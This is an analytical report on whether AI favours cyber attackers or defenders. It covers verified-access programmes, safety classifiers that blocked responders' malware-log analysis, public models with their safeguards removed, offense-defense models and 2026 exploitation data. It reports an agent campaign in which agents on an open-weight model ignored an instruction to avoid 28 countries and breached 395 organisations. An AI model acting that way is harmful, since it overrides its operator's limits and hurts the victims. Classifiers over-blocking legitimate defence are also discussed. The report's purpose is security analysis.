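A verified account gives the provider information that the text of a request lacks, but getting verified can take too long in an emergency. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is about as long as the intruders were inside Hugging Face's systems, and on many business plans an administrator must also switch the access on after approval. Responders therefore have to apply before an incident.

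Some responders may not qualify for verified access. Anthropic considers the legal environment in which an organisation operates, including the risk that someone could force it to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, which could be a problem for a firm that investigates break-ins for the police. Responders with verified access would still have to send the attack log, with any credentials in it, to another company.

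A local model avoids both the approval and the data transfer. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose one and check it before they need it. Lee, writing for SANS, is blunter: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Lee also helped write a post-mortem of the incident for the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group. More than 50 security leaders contributed to it, and Hugging Face's team provided a firsthand account.

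The advice to choose a model early is sound. Forrester, a research firm, points out that Hugging Face had to decide in the middle of an attack whether to trust an outside model and the people who supplied it. A company could make that decision before an attack and test the model on the log of an old incident whose outcome it knows. GLM-5.2 did much worse than the leading US models when government agencies tested its ability to attack a network, but understanding a log is a different task, and GLM-5.2 did it well enough in this incident.

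Many organisations don't have the hardware or staff to run a large model, however. Attackers can also exploit the permissiveness that made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the company's site held more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. A defender who downloads an already public model doesn't add to this danger. But the remedy depends on developers continuing to publish capable models that will process attack code, and one argument for restricting such models is that attackers can use them too.

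Narrower classifiers would help even responders who have not prepared. Anthropic has already narrowed Fable's biology classifier. It rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It then checked that the new version still generally caught dangerous requests.

A similar revision for hacking could include thousands of examples of harmless questions paired with alarming logs. The classifier would also need to judge the model's answer together with the request, as Anthropic's newer constitutional classifiers do. It could then allow a timeline of a past attack, which is safe to release even if the log behind it is full of exploits, and still block a new exploit. These changes would reduce mistakes without helping attackers much, because the classifier would still check the answers that matter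 most to them.

For a company that can afford it, a tested local model is the most dependable of these remedies because no provider can interrupt it. Narrower classifiers would help everyone else the most. Verified accounts are best suited to work such as exploit writing, where the user's purpose remains unclear even when the request is fully understood.

### Changes since July

OpenAI added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber soon after the incident, and in August it lifted the outer filters for defenders approved for Daybreak Blue.

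Before Anthropic changed its terms in October, verification offered a single level of access and did not cover Mythos or Fable, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. Verification lifted blocks on dual-use work, but requests that the classifiers flagged as prohibited use stayed blocked. Even a verified responder might therefore have had trouble analyzing a log full of malware. Defense Access now explicitly covers such work.

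These changes mainly help people who have applied for verification. Taking malware apart is benign under the July categories, but in an October version of its help page, Anthropic warned that the classifiers on its general models might interrupt malware analysis. It told professionals whose work was being blocked to apply for verification.

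## Studies of whether attackers or defenders gain more

Giving more people access to permissive AI models makes sense if defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Researchers have used mathematical models, contests between AI agents and records of real attacks to study which side gains more.

### Why more searching may help attackers first

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when both sides put more effort into a conflict. In one example, a ground invasion, a defender with few troops cannot cover a long border, so an attacker who concentrates forces at one point breaks through. If both armies grow, the breakthroughs get bigger at first. Eventually the defender has enough troops to hold the whole line, and further growth favours the defence.

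They found the same pattern in the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has *N* flaws that nobody knows about. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*. A flaw that both find is useless to the attacker, because the defender fixes it. The defender has missed a share (*N* − *D*)/*N* of all flaws, so the attacker can expect to keep *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N*. If each side finds *x* flaws, the attacker can expect to keep *x*(1 − *x*/*N*), which rises until each side has found half the flaws, then falls to zero when each has found them all.

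Garfinkel and Dafoe assume in their model that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that nobody adds new flaws, and that finding flaws doesn't get harder. They report that relaxing these assumptions doesn't change the basic pattern. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might when using similar AI tools, the defender does better.

The model also assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find, which matters more now that AI agents find flaws faster than people can patch them. If defenders instead fix only a share *q* of the flaws they find, the attacker keeps *x*(1 − *qx*/*N*). The table compares full repair with half repair in a program with 1,000 flaws.

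| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if defenders fix all they find | Usable by the attacker if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 95 |
| 500 | 250 | 375 |
| 900 | 90 | 495 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 500 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, the number of flaws the attacker can exploit peaks when each side has found 500. At a lower repair rate *q*, the peak moves to *N*/(2*q*), where *N* is the total number of flaws. If defenders fix half or fewer of the flaws they find, more searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker until every flaw has been found. Nearly all the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced it. Those findings were recent, but the repair rate will have to rise a long way before this calculation favours defenders.

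It is also unclear how close defenders are to the turning point of finding half of all flaws. The yearly rediscovery rates of roughly 6 to 20% in the 2017 studies suggest that they were then well short of it. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous. They thought it would decisively favour defenders in the long run if defenders could find a large majority of their flaws faster than programmers added new ones.

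### What decides whether publishing helps

In 2019, AI researchers often defended the release of text generators by comparing it to the disclosure of software flaws. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) thought this comparison was misleading because the effect of publishing depends on the field. For example, in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called this irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

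To judge how much publication helps attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe ask what attackers would have learned anyway and whether they can use what they read. Experts gain little because they could make the discovery themselves, and novices because they cannot apply it. The people who gain most have enough skill to use the knowledge but not to discover it. For defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether they already had the knowledge, how many will work on a solution, whether one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

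A hypothetical agent searches open-source programs for flaws, writes an input that crashes each program, and drafts a patch. Its developer is considering publishing the agent and its weights.

| Question | Answer for this agent | Effect on the case for publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find these flaws anyway? | Some of them, since capable open-weight models are already public | Stronger the more they would find |
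| Can attackers use the results? | A crash is not an exploit, but other models can sometimes build one from it | Weaker |
| Would defenders find the flaws anyway? | Large companies with vetted access probably would, but small projects might not | Stronger for small projects |
| Does a fix exist? | Usually, because a programmer can change the code | Stronger |
| How quickly do fixes spread? | Within weeks for a browser, but over years for some hospital equipment | Stronger for browsers, weaker for equipment |

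In a simple model, whether publishing an agent helps defenders depends on how many flaws attackers would find anyway and how many defenders fix in time. Suppose the agent can find 100 flaws. Without it, attackers would find a share *c* of them, and nobody would fix any. If the developer publishes the agent, attackers can find all 100, but defenders fix a share *q* in time. Attackers are then left with 100(1 − *q*) flaws instead of 100*c*, so publishing helps if *c* + *q* is greater than 1. If only vetted defenders get the agent, attackers are left with 100*c*(1 − *q*). The figures below are invented.

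| Software | Attackers find anyway | Fixed in time with vetted access | Fixed in time with open release | Usable flaws: no release | Usable flaws: vetted access | Usable flaws: open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 50% | 90% | 90% | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Hospital equipment | 50% | 30% | 30% | 50 | 35 | 70 |
| Small open-source library | 90% | 20% | 60% | 90 | 72 | 40 |

Vetted access works best for the browser, whose maker would be in the programme anyway. Open release works best for the small library, because attackers already know most of the flaws and vetting excludes many of the people who could fix them. For the hospital equipment, open release is worse than doing nothing. The calculation counts all flaws as equally serious and treats every flaw attackers find as one they can exploit, so it overstates the danger of an agent that produces only crashes.

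The share of flaws that attackers would find anyway can rise within days if news of them leaks. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes someone who used AI agents to find an unpatched flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about". This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a rumour can now be nearly as useful to attackers as a report.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a researcher weighing a release should not excuse it on the grounds that others have published something similar or soon will, and should ask instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This directly challenges marginal-risk arguments such as Moonshot's. It is persuasive for models that nobody has published yet, because every developer could otherwise justify a release by pointing to the next developer, but less so for weights that are already public.

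Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and would do so more often than publishing software flaws. Much AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which are hard to change. An AI agent that finds software flaws is a partial exception, because those flaws can be patched.

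The Grover team found that fake articles that had already got past its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe saw this as a reason not to make such a detector freely available.

### A contest between attacking and defending agents

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) compared AI attackers and defenders in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a site for practising hacking. In each match, each of two teams received an identical vulnerable machine and had 15 minutes to defend it and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had full control of its machine, while the attacker started with only a network address. A team lost points if its services stopped working.

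| Result | Teams, out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found a flaw in its own machine | 28 | 60.9% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Broke into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both and kept every intruder out | 7 | 15.2% |

Agents patched flaws significantly more often than they broke in, but this lead disappeared when a defence counted as successful only if it also kept services running. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, and some of those changes broke services. According to the match results, 14 of the 25 teams that patched a flaw lost some service time, but so did 7 of the 21 that patched nothing, so patching was not the only cause.

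Balassone and colleagues describe their results under stricter definitions of defence as near parity and as evidence against an inevitable attacker advantage. The sample is too small to establish near parity. Under the strictest definition, the 95% confidence interval runs from a defenders' lead of about 4 percentage points to an attackers' lead of about 30.

The result also depends on what counts as a successful defence. If defence means only keeping intruders out, it succeeded on 33 of the 46 machines (72%), but many of those survived because the attacking agent was slow or unskilled. Patching a flaw did not obviously help, since intruders got into 8 of the 25 patched machines and 5 of the 21 unpatched ones. Some probably entered before the patch or through a second flaw, and flaws that were easy to patch may also have been easy to exploit.

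The contest had other limitations. The agents sometimes needed human help, and 15 minutes was often too short for a full attack. The model dates from May 2025 and is far weaker than those of late 2026. The researchers were also testing their own framework, and they end the paper's summary by urging defenders to adopt open-source frameworks like it. But they settled on a plan for the statistical analysis before collecting data, so they are less likely to have chosen tests to suit the results.

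Testing every skill on the same software is still the right approach, because separate tests can differ in difficulty. Command-injection flaws let an attacker make a program run unwanted commands. In this contest, agents broke into machines with these flaws in 8 of 16 attempts, and defenders detected 10 of 16. With database-injection flaws, attackers failed all four times and defenders detected all four. The researchers call these breakdowns exploratory, and the samples are very small.

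DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge scored AI systems on finding and patching the same flaws, but did not require them to build full exploits. The results therefore show that AI can repair most of the planted flaws it finds, but not whether attackers could have exploited them sooner.

### Expert assessments

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation by the body that advises the US government on science, predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term, mainly because it speeds up their work more than defenders' work. AI can turn finding flaws, building exploits and deceiving people into quick automated tasks. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate between teams and install patches without breaking anything, and much of that work is still limited by how quickly their organisations can act.

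According to the consultation, AI could favour defenders in the longer term by making protection continuous. A company's AI agents could constantly look for flaws, repair them and watch for intruders, using a shared, up-to-date picture of its systems. Attackers would find this hard to copy because they cannot see the inside of a network as its owner can. Limits on access to models and hardware might give defenders more time, but the consultation expresses doubt that they will last.

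The consultation is an informed judgement. The National Academies state that it contains no formal findings or recommendations, and that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI attacks or defends.

In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank CNAS, Withers (2025) judged that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, because it can watch large networks constantly and react at the speed of an automated attack. Defenders can also share tools and data openly, whereas attackers usually work in secret. Withers then examined three developments that could reverse the defenders' advantage.

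Running costs are the most relevant to defensive models. Conventional security software costs almost nothing to run on an extra machine, but the strongest AI models work better the longer they run. Suppose a thorough search costs $100 per program. A company with 10,000 programs would pay $1 million to search them all, while an attacker could pick ten and pay $1,000. Defenders can reduce this disadvantage by sharing the cost of searching common software, but that doesn't help with code that only one company uses. Withers also notes that the price of a given level of AI ability had fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, though the newest models remained expensive.

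Another concern is that AI agents could automate entire attacks. Sophisticated operations used to take months of preparation, which may partly explain why cyberattacks had a modest role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. If agents did this preparation, governments could attack when they chose. Unreliable AI also hurts defenders more than attackers, because an attacker who doesn't mind collateral damage can try again, while a defender's faulty patch may shut down a hospital.

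Withers writes more about these dangers than about the benefits, but says this is because of how serious the dangers would be, not because the evidence for them is stronger. Withers concludes that the balance is "not predetermined" and will vary between tools.

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, catalogued how people were using AI at each stage of attack and defence. They rated each use on a four-step scale from no demonstrated effect to large-scale use in the real world. Attackers were already using AI on a large scale for fraud and other deception of people, while most AI attacks on software were still research demonstrations. Defenders used AI to detect threats but rarely to sort or repair flaws. The researchers concluded that AI would probably favour attackers in the short term, and that defenders could gain the advantage later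 with coordinated effort.

Parts of that catalogue are already out of date. It excluded attacks on cryptography because it considered them beyond AI's abilities, but in November 2026 Anthropic published one that an AI model had found. The argument about slow repair has held up better. All three assessments rely to some extent on that argument and on the observation that an attacker needs only one way in, so their partial agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

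### Scanning code before release

The strongest reason to expect defenders to gain more is that a developer can search a program before anyone else has it. At that point attackers cannot exploit the flaws, and customers don't have to install a repair. If the developer scans a program with 1,000 flaws and removes 800, an attacker who later finds half of the remaining flaws gets 100 instead of 500. An attacker using the same tool may do even worse, because the developer has already used it to find the flaws it detects best.

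The delay in installing patches that the expert assessments emphasise does not weaken this argument, but the argument applies mainly to new code and much less to software already in use, such as OpenBSD with its 27-year-old flaw. Open-source code is often public while programmers are still writing it, so attackers can scan it at the same time. A stronger model may also find flaws next year that this year's model missed.

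Withers doubts that scanning will run out of flaws to find. The report describes modern software as dense with vulnerabilities, and Withers expects more powerful tools to keep finding them under current development methods. If so, defenders will remain on the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve for a long time, except where they can write new software to a much higher standard.

### Exploitation and patching in 2026

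Most current data come from companies that sell security products, so their counts are best considered separately from their conclusions. The fullest account is VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). It covers 495 flaws for which VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, recorded the first evidence of attacks in the first half of the year. Google published a separate count, made by its threat researchers from January to August (Greig, 2026).

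| Measure | Earlier | 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half | Garrity |
| Share of exploited flaws attacked on or before the day of publication | 28.9% in 2025 | 23.4% in the first half | Garrity |
| New flaws published per month | 5,045 in January | 10,740 in August | Greig |
| Flaws both published and exploited in the period | 127 in all of 2025 | 141 in eight months | Greig |

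The fall in the median from 120 to 80 days suggests that attackers are getting faster, but it is not conclusive, because the median can also fall when attackers start using fewer old flaws. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, roughly the same as in comparable earlier periods. According to Google's figures, the monthly number of newly exploited flaws rose to about two thirds above the 2025 average.

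Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 exploited flaws of high or critical severity among those newly published in 2025, up from 71 the year before. This count differs greatly from VulnCheck's because the two cover different sets of flaws. VulnCheck includes flaws published in earlier years, and a third of its cases involve systems for managing website content. Changes within one company's count are more informative than comparisons between companies.

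Defenders are not keeping up with patching. Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* that the median time to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit is 87 days. The security company Tenable, summarising Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, says that the median time to patch rose by 11 days in a year and that attackers got in through exploited flaws in 31% of breaches. Defenders also have more flaws to patch. CyberScoop reported that Microsoft's monthly update fixed a record 206 flaws in June and then 622 in July.

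The 87-day median and VulnCheck's 80-day median come from different datasets, so the one-week gap between them doesn't show that attackers are ahead. Neither median measures how many machines were exposed when an attack began. Faster patching also wouldn't have prevented the nearly one in four cases in which attackers struck on or before the day of publication.

The evidence that AI caused these changes is weaker than the evidence that they happened. Google's researchers found that attackers were increasingly exploiting flaws that already had patches, and thought AI might be making this easier. In November, Laurente-Ticong (2026) reported in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google had found an AI framework designed to turn patches into exploits. This supports the researchers' explanation but doesn't show how many of the 141 flaws attackers used AI to exploit.

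Individual cases provide more direct evidence. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in May, Google described what it called the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. Google attributed the exploit to AI because of features of the code, including an invented severity score. The criminals planned to attack many targets, but their mistakes probably hindered them.

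A campaign that began at the end of August was far more successful. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter article from the venture capital firm a16z, relays an account by the security company GreyNoise. One person used several hundred agents to attack print-management software through two flaws that had been public for four days. The agents broke into the first victim within four hours and went on to compromise 395 organisations in 48 countries, about half of them schools. They ran on a cheap open-weight model and ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries. GreyNoise sells threat data, so it has an interest in such stories. If its count is right, though, one person with a freely available model can now attack faster than most organisations can patch.

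Garrity concludes that AI vulnerability discovery has been overhyped and for now helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers had exploited only 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 published flaws found with AI, about the same rate as for all flaws. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from its search for flaws, but only 126 had become entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and attackers had exploited one of those.

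Timing may explain part of this calm. Project Glasswing began in April, so when the period ended, many of the flaws it had found had been public for less than VulnCheck's 80-day median. Flaws that Anthropic had reported privately would not yet have appeared in the catalogue. The comparison also counts flaws that defenders found and published, but leaves out attacks in which criminals used AI to exploit flaws that someone else had found. Google's analysis is another reason for caution, because AI-discovered flaws were more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google*.

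### Using the evidence in a release decision

None of these studies compared the effects of releasing a model openly with the effects of restricting the same model. National figures on exploitation also combine the effects of every model, attacker and patching team, so a developer cannot use them to estimate the effect of one more agent.

A developer can still estimate the missing quantities for its own agent. To learn what attackers would find without the agent, it can run the best public models on the same software with the same budget and count how many of the agent's findings they reproduce. To learn how many flaws defenders would fix in time, it can privately report a sample of the flaws and count the working patches that users have installed after 30 and 90 days. The contest by Balassone and colleagues is a good reason to check that services still run after each patch.

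The answers will vary by type of software and over time. An agent for equipment that owners rarely update may be unsafe to publish while it is well ahead of public models, but may add little risk a few months later, when those models catch up. Suppose users have installed fixes for 60 of 500 reported flaws (12%) after 90 days. On the simple arithmetic above, open release would then reduce the number of usable flaws only if attackers could already find more than 88% of the 500.
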